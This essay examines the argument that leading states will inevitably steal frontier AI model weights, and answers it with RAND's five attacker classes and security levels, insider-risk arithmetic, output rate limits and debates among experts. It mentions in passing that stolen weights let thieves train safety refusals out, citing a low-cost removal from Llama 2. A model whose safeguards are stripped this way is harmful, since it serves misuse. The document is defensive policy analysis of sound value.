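# "States will steal the weights anyway": the objection to securing AI models, and RAND's five security levels as a reply

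## Why states were expected to get the weights whatever the defences

AI model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, which determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Companies that build frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, mostly keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights can run the model without the company. For a long time this was a question of trade secrets. As the models improved, governments and researchers began to worry that terrorists or hostile states would get hold of one, and protecting weights became a subject of its own. The best-known work on it is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by a team under Sella Nevo at the research organisation RAND. It sorts attackers into five classes and defences into five matching levels.

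One objection to securing AI models is that a leading state determined to steal the weights will get them anyway, which would make the effort futile. The objection mostly comes up in interviews, where a host raises it with a security specialist, who concedes at least half of it.

### What a thief would get

A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run. Nevo's team cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At that rate, someone with a stolen copy could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Training has since become more expensive. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI, in which the most expensive single run by July 2026 cost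 hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the GPT-4 level on the same (uncertain) scale.

A thief also escapes the developer's control, as Nevo explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor what customers do with it, but it can't monitor the use of a stolen copy. Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals out. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, reported that a group at Palisade Research had done so with Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

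The thief still needs servers, some engineers and the model's architecture, which is the layout that the weights fill. Nevo regards these as minor next to the cost of producing the weights. The architecture is also much harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can memorise it. A company has a better chance of guarding the weights. Nevo's team assumed that a frontier model takes up terabytes, which makes copying it easier to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

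### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the case for fatalism has four premises:

1. The most capable states have already broken into targets that were more precious than any AI model, and whose owners had more practice at keeping secrets.
2. An attacker needs one open path. A defender has to close all of them.
3. Weights earn nothing in a vault. They have to stay in use, often on machines that customers reach over the internet.
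4. Intelligence services have known whole classes of attack decades before the public did, so a defender cannot even list the paths to close.

Conclusion: if a top state makes a company's weights a priority, it will get them, whatever the company does.

Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, supports the first premise with the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone. Chinese state hackers still stole many of the plans and designs, and China built a similar aircraft. But the hackers got in through the less secure firms among the many that worked on the project. The case is therefore good evidence that a secret's value does not protect it, but weaker evidence that strong defences fail.

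States also have the staff to try often. In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Nevo and co-author Dan Lahav passed on an estimate from people in the intelligence community that China directly employs over 100,000 attackers. Ladish points out that most names on leaked target lists from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, never appeared in any public disclosure, so the public record probably understates what such attackers take. Failed attempts mostly stay out of the news too, so outsiders cannot work out a success rate from the famous cases.

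The standard illustration of the second premise is the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. SolarWinds sells software that businesses use to manage their networks. In Nevo's account, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service seems to have reached the company through resellers of Microsoft products. The group then tampered with the system that assembles SolarWinds' programs. The developers saw their own legitimate code, while customers received a version with a backdoor, a hidden way in, through an ordinary software update. Some 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers picked more than 200 of them for further intrusion, each run by a human operator, and the victims included Microsoft, NATO, the Pentagon and the US Treasury. The attackers had undetected access for about 14 months before the security firm FireEye noticed odd activity in some client networks.

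Those organisations could have secured their own systems perfectly and still been breached, because the attackers got in through a supplier, and probably through that supplier's own supplier before that. But Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that any specific attack can be prevented, and that the difficulty is the number of different attacks someone might try. He also cautioned that the intruders got only some of the Pentagon's documents.

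States could also get the weights through employees. Nevo imagines a company that lets 50 people read the full weights and is 98% confident in each of them. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. The 98% is illustrative, but a company would need far more confidence than that in each person to make a leak unlikely. Nova DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect, said in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours that an attacker could win over somebody without access to the weights, such as an operations worker or a security guard whose phone is on the company wifi.

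The third premise distinguishes weights from the secrets that people do manage to keep. DasSarma and the host, Rob Wiblin, discussed a set of encryption keys that much of the internet's security depends on. Wiblin said they sit in an underground vault behind armed guards, and six of nine keyholders must meet to open it. As far as DasSarma knew, nobody had ever stolen them. But the keys are tiny and their owners seldom need them, whereas a company that sells a model needs its weights constantly. DasSarma also described the closed facilities where the US military develops software. Staff there pass through a metal detector and never take code outside. He thought this arrangement was not very feasible for a model that serves customers online.

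Even a fully disconnected system can be attacked as long as people use it. Stuxnet, the malware that made centrifuges in Iran's nuclear facilities destroy themselves, could spread on USB sticks to networks with no outside connection. It used at least four zero-days, which are software flaws known to the attacker but not to the maker. According to Nevo, an isolated AI cluster would have the same weakness because its operators must bring in training data and security updates and carry finished models out. He still thinks isolation makes an attack much harder. The defender also has an advantage because a weight thief must bring terabytes back out, whereas Stuxnet only had to get in and break machines.

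Nevo's example for the fourth premise is differential cryptanalysis, a method for breaking encryption. Academic researchers discovered it in the late 1980s, and it worked against the vast majority of existing ciphers. Several years later, people at IBM revealed that they had known of it since about the mid-1970s. When they had taken it to the NSA, the agency already knew of it and apparently persuaded them to keep quiet. So for at least some 14 years, cipher designers who hadn't learned of the method didn't know to defend against it. Similarly, several governments knew around the Second World War that they could eavesdrop on the electromagnetic radiation that equipment gives off, but the first unclassified discussion of this was in 1985.

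This is the hardest premise to test, because outsiders learn how far ahead the agencies are only many years later, if at all. Both examples are old, and the open research community in computer security has grown enormously since, so agencies may no longer hold leads of that length. A defender can reasonably assume that some lead exists, but nobody outside the agencies can say how much it would help against a particular company's servers.

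### The leaks of Llama and Miqu

Two well-known models had leaked by early 2024, but neither leak is much evidence of what a determined state could do. Nevo's team mentions them in its introduction as at least one case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023. Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and, by Nevo's account, planned to release them openly. As far as he knows, one person with access published them. Miqu, which leaked in 2024, came from the French company Mistral and was close to a model that Mistral sold through a paid service. Mistral had been sharing it quite freely with clients. An employee of one client uploaded it anonymously to Hugging Face, a public website for models, and Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader credit the company. Neither leak required a state, because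 in both cases many people held the file, the developer was not trying hard to guard it, and the person who leaked it expected no serious consequences. The lasting lesson from Llama was that trained-in safeguards count for little once the weights are public, as users quickly showed.

In 2022, Wiblin asked DasSarma whether anyone had ever stolen a machine learning model. She could not think of a case, and added that a victim would probably have kept it quiet.

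### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that states will steal the weights anyway may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

Some people who raise the objection mean that no defence can stop the theft. Wiblin suggested to DasSarma that the field had no reliable way to keep a really advanced, well-funded adversary from taking data, and she answered that this was "kind of right". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was blunter in August 2023, when the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked whether the company could protect the weights of Claude 2 if stealing them were a state's top priority. He answered, "No. They would succeed." He was describing one firm of roughly 150 people at the time, so his answer does not show that no firm could ever do better. Wiblin made the more general claim in a 2023 conversation with the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky,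 which appears in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said that even if the greatest computer security effort in history raised the price of a theft to a billion dollars, that would still be "peanuts" to China. Wiblin was arguing against his own view, but some of the experts whom Nevo's team consulted did hold this position.

Others mean that a company could stop the theft, but that doing so would not be worth it. This is closer to what DasSarma had in mind when she discussed the 2022 hack of the chipmaker Nvidia. Wiblin suggested to her that Nvidia would have had to restrict access to its designs so tightly that the damage to its work outweighed the protection, and that people should therefore expect thieves to get anything so valuable. She called that a good expectation to have, but said it "might not be what actually happens". Ladish guessed that protection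 against the top states would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and stressed that this was a rough guess. A company that spent that much on security would fall behind rivals that did not.

The second claim depends on figures that keep changing. In 2022 DasSarma was describing files of a couple of gigabytes that cost millions to produce. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total covers the whole company rather than one model, but a firm of that size has more to lose and can afford more security. A company also weighs security against its own losses, and if a stolen model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the loss would fall on other people. A level of protection that is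 bad business for the company could still be worth the money once those losses are counted.

The third claim is that stopping the theft would be pointless because the same capability will spread anyway, through rivals' research, openly released models or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a stolen frontier model adds little if models with public weights are only a couple of months behind. Weights also reveal little about how to build the next model. Banerjee stops short of calling prevention pointless, however, and makes an exception for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, since a lagging country could use the copy to leap ahead. Nevo is concerned with models that can help somebody do something terrible, and it makes no difference to him that the developer has a better one a few months later.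 He thus answers the point about stolen models going out of date, but not the point about open models, which would put the same dangerous ability within everyone's reach. Much therefore depends on how long open models take to catch up.

The first and third claims are also in tension. A state will commit its best people and its stock of zero-days to a theft only if the weights are worth a great deal. If an equivalent model will be free to download within months, the weights are worth much less, so anyone who believes this should expect fewer top-priority attempts to steal them.

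## RAND's 2024 report: five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND's framework starts from the same observation that a state puts far more effort into some thefts than into others. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) therefore classifies attacking operations rather than attackers. If an intelligence agency runs a routine operation against one company and a top-priority operation against another, the two fall into different classes.

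### How the team made its estimates

The team published an interim version in 2023 that listed about 40 kinds of attack, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The final version is based largely on interviews with 32 experts, according to its methods chapter (the conclusion gives 31). Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, two specialised in insider threats, and 18 were current or former employees of frontier AI companies. People from AI companies therefore strongly influenced what counted as feasible. The government specialists, who presumably know most about state operations, made up less than a fifth of those interviewed.

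The team compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker gets closer to the weights, from the interviews and the published literature. Four of the nine categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and going around that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, hard-to-get access to data and networks (wiretaps, for example), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence such as bribery and extortion. The team included a vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, it included a vector if most of the experts who commented on it thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts said such attacks had happened out of public view.

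The experts then helped score every vector for every class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. The team circulated draft scores, took corrections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough consensus, not a mathematical average. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states.

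Social engineering, or tricking people into giving access, scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 for organised criminals. Direct access to zero-days at scale scores 1 for amateurs, 2 for criminals, 4 for a routine state operation and 5 for a top-priority one. States can collect zero-days in ways that others can't. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the channels through which researchers report flaws to software makers, and get a steady supply of new ones.

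The experts judged attacks on an average technology company with only standard, widely available security. For attacks on a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company had it. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. A high score therefore does not mean that the attacker would probably get the weights. More than half of the scores for top-priority state operations are 5s, which supports the claim that such a state could get into an ordinary company. The scores do not measure its chances against a company that had built its defences to stop such a state.

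### The five classes and their levels

Nevo and colleagues defined five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the staff, time and money behind a single operation. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection needed against the class with the same number. The fourth column of the table shows how many of the 38 attack vectors they scored above 1 for each class.

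| Class of operation | Staff and time | Budget | Vectors scored above 1 | Promise of the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | 10 | SL1: "can likely thwart" |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 15 | SL2: "can likely thwart most" |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with access | Up to $1 million | 29 | SL3: "can likely thwart" |
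| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million | 37 | SL4: "can likely thwart most" |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, several years | Up to $1 billion | 38 | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state also has legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and infrastructure and access that it built up earlier, over decades in the case of OC5. An estimate of the cost of developing an attack from scratch can therefore be far higher than what a state that already has the tools would spend. The definition of OC5 also includes the fatalists' fourth premise, because it assumes that the attackers know things the public will not learn for years.

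The team estimated that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations get OC5 priority. For scale, the team cited a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

OC3 is the most mixed class because it includes both crime syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled researcher, who has far fewer resources but is already inside the organization. Nevo's team grouped them because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The number of available attack vectors nearly doubles from OC2 to OC3, as bribery, extortion, wiretaps and direct physical access become feasible. It grows by only eight from OC3 to OC4. The bigger change is in how well the attacks work, with two vectors scoring 5 for OC3, nine for OC4 and 20 for OC5.

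The promised protection gets weaker as the attacker gets stronger, though not evenly. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateur attempts. The definitions of SL2 and SL4 promise only that a system can likely thwart "most" of the relevant attempts, while the SL3 definition omits "most". The SL5 definition drops "likely" and says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". A company could meet that definition and still lose its weights to a top state, so someone who believes that such a state will always get through some of the time could accept it. A looser summary in the same chapter goes further and describes an SL5 system simply as "protected" from these operations, but the later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps the word "plausibly".

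### How the team assigned defences to levels

Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that the team judged to be the minimum for that level. To place a measure, the team looked at the vector it blocks, found the weakest class of attacker that scores above 1 on that vector, and put the measure in the level with the same number as that class. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also taken every measure listed for SL1 to SL3.

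For example, attacks on software that the owner has not updated score 3 for OC1, so rules on updates begin at SL1, where the company normally has two weeks to install them. By SL3, staff have two days to install critical security updates on their devices. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so a programme against insider threats begins at SL3. Side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from physical traces such as a machine's electricity use or noise, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so SL4 includes protection against the simplest of them and SL5 includes more advanced countermeasures.

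Nevo's team counted eight vectors that are likely out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5. Going by the scores, they are:

- backdoors that somebody has deliberately built into security products
- model extraction, which means reconstructing the weights from a model's responses
- side-channel attacks
- getting past physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
- armed break-ins
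- placing a trained agent among the company's job candidates
- gaining leverage over the company itself, for instance as an investor

Military takeover also fits the description, with a score of 2 for OC5 and 1 for every other class. The summary gives "about a dozen" as the number of vectors that only states could use. The exact count matters less than the kind of attack, because a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered most of these vectors.

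One weakness of the rule is that a score of 1 covers anything up to a one-in-five chance of success, so a benchmark can leave out defences against an attack that would occasionally succeed. The chance that at least one attack succeeds also rises if many groups of the same class try. But the team treated the rule as a starting point and revised the lists with the experts over several rounds. Some of the most demanding requirements, such as the independent layers at SL3 and above, limit the damage when any defence fails rather than block one particular attack vector.

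### What changes from SL3 to SL5

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of standard security measures such as multifactor login, encryption and guarded data centres. At SL2, an outside firm also tests the defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, although the team called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. From SL3 on, a company has to protect the weights from its own staff.

SL3 protects the weights partly by cutting the number of people with access. No more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights, and only through a channel that limits how much data comes out. No more than 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and no more than 20 may make copies. Nobody's access is permanent. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or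 unworkable.

The caps are easier to work under if most people never need the weights file, so SL3 requires restricted interfaces that let staff use the weights without reading them. A customer can send a prompt and receive text, and a researcher can adjust the model through a few functions that the security team has reviewed. Even a function that returns one weight at a time would allow too much access, since somebody could call it until they had them all. Much of the burden falls on researchers, because popular software for debugging and for interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) gives its users full access to the weights and so fails the requirement.

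At SL4, the benchmark no longer relies on software at the critical points. The weights sit in a physically separate setup, hardware limits the rate at which data can leave it, and connections to the outside run through simple devices that cannot execute arbitrary code. The benchmark also calls for confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, so an intruder who controlled the rest of the server would find them encrypted. The protected part runs only code that the company has approved and audited, and it releases only the model's response.

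The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. But in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use on graphics processors, which run most large models, and existing versions did not protect against physical attacks. The team therefore required it only "when available".

SL4 also gives the security team more power in the company. The team grows from at least two dozen people at SL3 to about 100, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience with capable state attackers. The team can veto product decisions, even commercially important ones.

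At SL5, training and any research that needs direct access to the weights move to a completely isolated network. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody may work on the system alone. Staff may not connect an outside device to repair an outage. These measures don't solve the problem behind the fatalists' third premise, that a company has to keep using its weights to earn money from them.

For that, Nevo's team borrowed an idea from how encryption keys are protected. A hardware security module is a sealed device that uses a key without revealing it. The team proposed a similar device for AI models, which would hold the weights, answer prompts and allow limited fine-tuning (further training), but would have no way to output the weights. They considered this far more robust than their other proposals, but knew of no existing implementation. They also left open how such devices would share weights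 during training, and how a company would copy a model to more of them when demand grew.

The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if they break one, the company has to treat the whole system's security as having failed. Of the measures in the benchmarks, the layers come closest to addressing attacks that nobody has thought of, since a flaw known only to a foreign agency should open one layer and leave the rest intact. RAND's team explained that the number should rise because stronger attackers have more zero-days and more surprises, but gave no calculation for why it should double. Eight layers with no common weakness would also be hard to build, because the same suppliers and staff may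 be responsible for several of them.

### "Currently not possible"

Nevo's team wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and that carrying out all its measures would likely require help from the national security community. They did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND thus agreed with the fatalists on one narrow point, that a company in 2024 could not stop a top state from taking a model it was selling online.

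The team disagreed with them about the future. It had avoided measures that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so most of the remaining work was development and construction. That could still take a long time, for example five years, so the team urged companies to start early on the slowest items, such as isolated networks and the new hardware. Companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they made them a priority. These included gathering all copies of the weights in a few monitored places, reducing the number of people with access and hiring skilled outsiders to attack the system.

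The estimates could still be too optimistic about defense. Many of the national security experts confirmed that the public record understates what states do, so a list based on known cases will miss some methods. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state that works in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were prepared to use force or legal power against it.

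*Securing AI Model Weights* does not specify which models need which level. Nevo's team thinks the level a model needs depends on what it can do, whether its abilities threaten national security, and whether people can get comparable abilities elsewhere. The team intended the benchmarks to help a company see whether its security falls well short of what experts would expect, not to serve as a certification standard. A company may reach the same protection by other means.

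*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, takes the same approach to the research know-how behind AI models, which is harder to guard because much of it is in people's heads. It uses the same five attacker classes, describes what it would take to protect a given secret from a given attacker, and leaves the choice to the organisation. It suggests that a company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its know-how.

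## The reply that partial security still counts, and the answers to it

A defence that a top state can sometimes beat may still be worth having. Nevo argued this on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, had reacted to the SolarWinds hack by saying that such systems would always be imperfect. Nevo agreed, but said that "there is very much such a thing as better security". The more a company invests in security, the more resources an attacker needs, so some organisations can't attack it at all and the rest are less likely to succeed.

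Few fatalists would deny that security keeps some attackers out. Their objection is about the most capable states, and a company can stop criminals without stopping China. Stopping criminals helps against misuse, since Nevo expects terrorist organisations and hacker groups to be among those who use models for harm. It would help less if whatever a top state stole soon reached everyone else, which can happen. The WannaCry ransomware, for example, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries using a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA.

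The experts disagreed most about how likely a company is to withstand top states. According to Nevo, some thought standard industry practice protects a company against even the most capable state operations, while others said no physically possible defense would stop them. RAND recorded a similar split over its two highest levels, except that the optimists there thought the SL3 benchmark, which is stricter than standard practice, would protect against every attacker.

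Nevo considers the first view clearly refuted, and the list of victims supports him. It includes American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft, and the security firm Kaspersky, where attackers infected employees' iPhones with spyware. The list is weaker evidence against the SL3 version, because it isn't publicly known which victims had comparable measures.

Nevo thinks the second view "slightly overstates it", because there is information that countries wanted and never got. He gave no examples, so listeners have to take this on trust. One good example would refute the claim that nothing ever stops a top state, but such cases are hard to document. If a state had quietly succeeded, the owner might still believe that it had failed, and a state that did fail may have moved on to something more urgent. Nevo may also know of cases he cannot discuss, since Rodriguez mentioned that Nevo couldn't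 talk about the most advanced recent hacks. His claim is modest, though, since he sees "huge uncertainty" about what a company would need if it also had a business to run.

### What layers and smaller teams do to the odds

Nevo's general remedy is defence in depth, the principle behind RAND's independent layers. If each layer has some chance of failing, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially as the company adds layers. The table illustrates this with made-up failure rates for the two, four and eight layers of SL3, SL4 and SL5.

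| Independent layers | Each fails half the time | Each fails 90% of the time | Each fails half the time, plus a 10% chance of a route around all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 66% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 43% | 10% |

Eight mediocre layers make a strong defence if they are independent and the attacker has to get through all of them. The third column is closer to what Nevo fears from a state. He said layers work well against an attacker with one or two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 or 100 may have zero-days for much of what the company uses.

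The last column shows what happens if there is also another way in. RAND warned that different kinds of attack often provide independent paths to the weights, so a forgotten copy on a less secure server can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence. If the chance of theft by such a path is 10%, the total chance of theft with eight layers is 1 − 0.9 × 0.996, or slightly more than 10%. A ninth layer would barely change that, so the company would do better to look for the forgotten copy.

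Nobody knows the real failure rates. A company can learn something about them by hiring a team to attack it, but no company can afford to rehearse a billion-dollar operation. Nevo suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that a company could approximate one more cheaply by giving the team inside information, credentials as if it had stolen them and, say, three cards that each let it pass one defence as if it had a zero-day. If the team then reaches the weights, the company can't dismiss the result just because the team used cards, since they represent what a more capable attacker would have.

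With insiders the arithmetic runs the other way, since every additional person with access is another possible leak. In Nevo's example, fifty people trusted at 98% each left about a 64% chance of a leak. Ten would leave 18%. When Nevo gave the interview, hundreds of people had access even at the labs he thought took security most seriously. At 98% each, 200 people would make a leak almost certain. To bring the risk from fifty people down to 10%, the company would need 99.8% confidence in each of them, and it has no way to measure loyalty that finely. It could leave the awkward cases out of its standard, which is roughly what Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, accused Anthropic of doing when it exempted theft by employees with access to systems that process the weights. (Anthropic called the change minor.)

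A company can more easily limit what one person can do alone. If copying the weights takes two people, and each person is again 98% likely to be loyal, the chance that a group contains at least two willing thieves is 26% for fifty people and under 2% for ten. The two would still have to find each other. These figures assume that people turn disloyal independently, which may not hold if one foreign agency is recruiting several of them. They also leave out attackers who take over an honest employee's computer.

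### Raising the cost of a theft

Better security can make an attack too expensive for an attacker with a fixed budget. A crime syndicate with $1 million cannot carry out an operation that costs $10 million. A state's costs are much harder to estimate, because it may already have the tools. In RAND's example, a way of running code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. If a state used it in 20 operations, that would come to $25,000 per operation.

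Each time a state exploits a software flaw, it risks exposing the flaw. Once the software maker finds out and fixes it, the state can no longer use it against other targets. A company that watches its network closely therefore makes an attack riskier for the state, even if it can't prevent one. This should deter routine operations more than top-priority ones, because a state that wants the weights more than any other target will accept the loss.

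### Making a theft slow

In the interview Nevo proposed a measure that would greatly slow a theft, though he did not argue that delay is valuable in itself. When researchers ran their own code on the weights, the server would send back no more than 100 bits per second. The limit would apply to all output, because a thief could disguise the weights as something else. Nevo thinks people can't take in more than 100 bits per second anyway. A chart takes a lot of data to send as a picture, but the server could send only the numbers behind it, and the researcher's own computer could draw it.

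At that rate, copying out one terabyte would take about 2,500 years. A thousand parallel connections would cut this to two and a half years, so the company has to limit total outflow as well as each connection. RAND explicitly argued that even if several researchers used their whole allowance to smuggle out weights, the time needed would make the effort less feasible or less useful.

The time the company gains depends on the settings. One of RAND's examples allows each approved researcher 1 gigabyte per month and limits the number of accounts to 50. A single researcher would need 83 years to extract a terabyte, and all fifty together would need 20 months. But a thief may not need the whole terabyte, because compressed models with only four bits per weight still work reasonably well, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights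 are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. On that assumption, fifty accounts could extract them in two months. An attacker would struggle to misuse fifty accounts for two months unnoticed, but two months is far less reassuring than 2,500 years.

Limiting researchers also leaves the product's output as a route for stealing the weights. Nevo estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits per day in 2024, enough to fill a terabyte in 80 days. At SL4, RAND would limit the data leaving a protected setup each year to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, so a service with ChatGPT's output would need about 90 separate setups, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. The experts heatedly debated such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were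 ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Delaying a theft helps if the model loses value in the meantime, or if people use the time to prepare. In a race between countries, a model a rival steals two years late may be worth little because newer models have overtaken it. Nevo accepted this point when Rodriguez raised it, but added that a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

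But his main worry is misuse, and a model that can help someone build a biological weapon becomes no safer when a newer one appears. Two years of delay would then help only if people used them to develop protections, such as vaccines or fixes for software the model could attack. Software is easier to protect, because the developer can use the model to find and fix flaws before anyone steals it.

### Is two years a reasonable target?

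*When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong written in reaction to OpenAI's o3 model, proposes that once AI speeds up AI research tenfold, developers should first use it to harden their defences, for instance by writing a secure operating system or patching flaws on a massive scale. One commenter objected that the plan underemphasised security. The commenter wanted models this capable to be protected so well that even a top-priority Chinese operation would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years.

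This target can be used to quantify the argument from time. If the risk is the same every year, an 80% chance of preventing theft for two years means an 11% chance of theft per year (1 − √0.8), and a 90% chance means 5%. Over five years, the chance of theft would grow to between 23 and 43%. So even a company that met the target would be delaying theft rather than ruling it out. The thief may also be able to choose among several companies. If five had comparable models, and each had an independent 90% chance of surviving a separate attempt, the chance that at least one lost its weights within two years would be 41%.

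The commenter took the target to be roughly what RAND means by SL5. The target is stricter, because SL5 only requires a plausible claim that the system would stop "most" top-priority operations, and "most" could mean just over half.

Another commenter, jbash, replied that fully state-proof security does not exist. The first commenter withdrew the word "fully" but kept the target. jbash took "top priority" to mean a priority of the whole Chinese state, as important as its own survival, and flatly ruled out 80% protection against that. The first commenter explained that it meant one of the year's top three cyberattacks, as in RAND's OC5. jbash still did not think it "reasonable to expect to protect a file that's in use" for two years.

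According to jbash, RAND's measures don't cover a whole set of standard espionage techniques, and companies would never adopt the measures, least of all the isolation and the restrictions on suppliers. jbash had worked in formal security and had often told people that only one thing would give them the assurance they wanted. They would refuse to do it, and usually adopted a poor substitute and pretended it was equivalent. jbash saw early signs of this in RAND's own benchmark, which calls for a "completely isolated network" but allows it external connections under strict limits.

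The wording is odd, and RAND does allow such connections for uses critical to production, where a company would be under the most pressure to make exceptions. But jbash did not name the missing techniques, and neither commenter had data to support their odds. Whether companies will refuse is also a separate question from whether the measures would work, so the prediction that they will refuse supports the view that companies won't pay for strong security more than the view that no defence can succeed.

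jbash, when asked for a better strategy, leaned towards preparing for the aftermath of a theft, but doubted that companies would do that either, because they would have to accept that their defences would probably fail. Companies can both secure the weights and prepare for a theft, and the preparations are more useful if the theft comes later.

### Brundage's case against "security doomers"

jbash also thought that security this strict would basically shut a company down. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had an answer to this kind of objection in March 2025. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, half-jokingly applies the term to people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it.

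He calls this view reasonable and concedes much of it. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute, and if teams don't share ideas, fewer people look at each problem. No company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that slowed research by 50%, or drove researchers to a rival, would be untenable. American companies could not require a security clearance of everyone, because they depend on too many non-citizens. They also lack a strong incentive to tighten security, since the public may never find out about a hack.

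Brundage's answer is to give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets, which an employee can remember and pass on in a sentence or two, and concentrate on the weights of the few models that matter most. Like Nevo's team, he relies on the weights being large and on few people needing direct access to them. A company could therefore check everything that passes through a data centre's cables, and require several people to approve any transfer of weights, while most of its staff worked much as before. This answers a large part of the objection that security slows research. It doesn't help people whose debugging or interpretability tools need full access, and Brundage doesn't estimate how much they would lose. He thinks nobody will know how far the burden of strong security can be reduced until companies try.

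He also proposes sharing the costs. Governments could fund confidential computing and free, well-documented designs for interfaces that let employees use a model without getting its weights, so that each company doesn't have to work them out alone. He compares this to how countries with better controls on nuclear weapons help others to secure theirs. Some security tools can also make work easier, such as single sign-on, which gives staff one login for many services. Shared research would lower the cost of developing the tools, but a company whose security made daily work harder than it was at its rivals would still be at a disadvantage.

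Brundage also gives examples of successful security, which Nevo's claim about history lacked. Many people would like to use a nuclear weapon against San Francisco or New York, but none has managed to get one, even though the weapons must be kept ready for use. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, routinely protect keys that would be worth billions to a thief, and billions of people rely on that protection.

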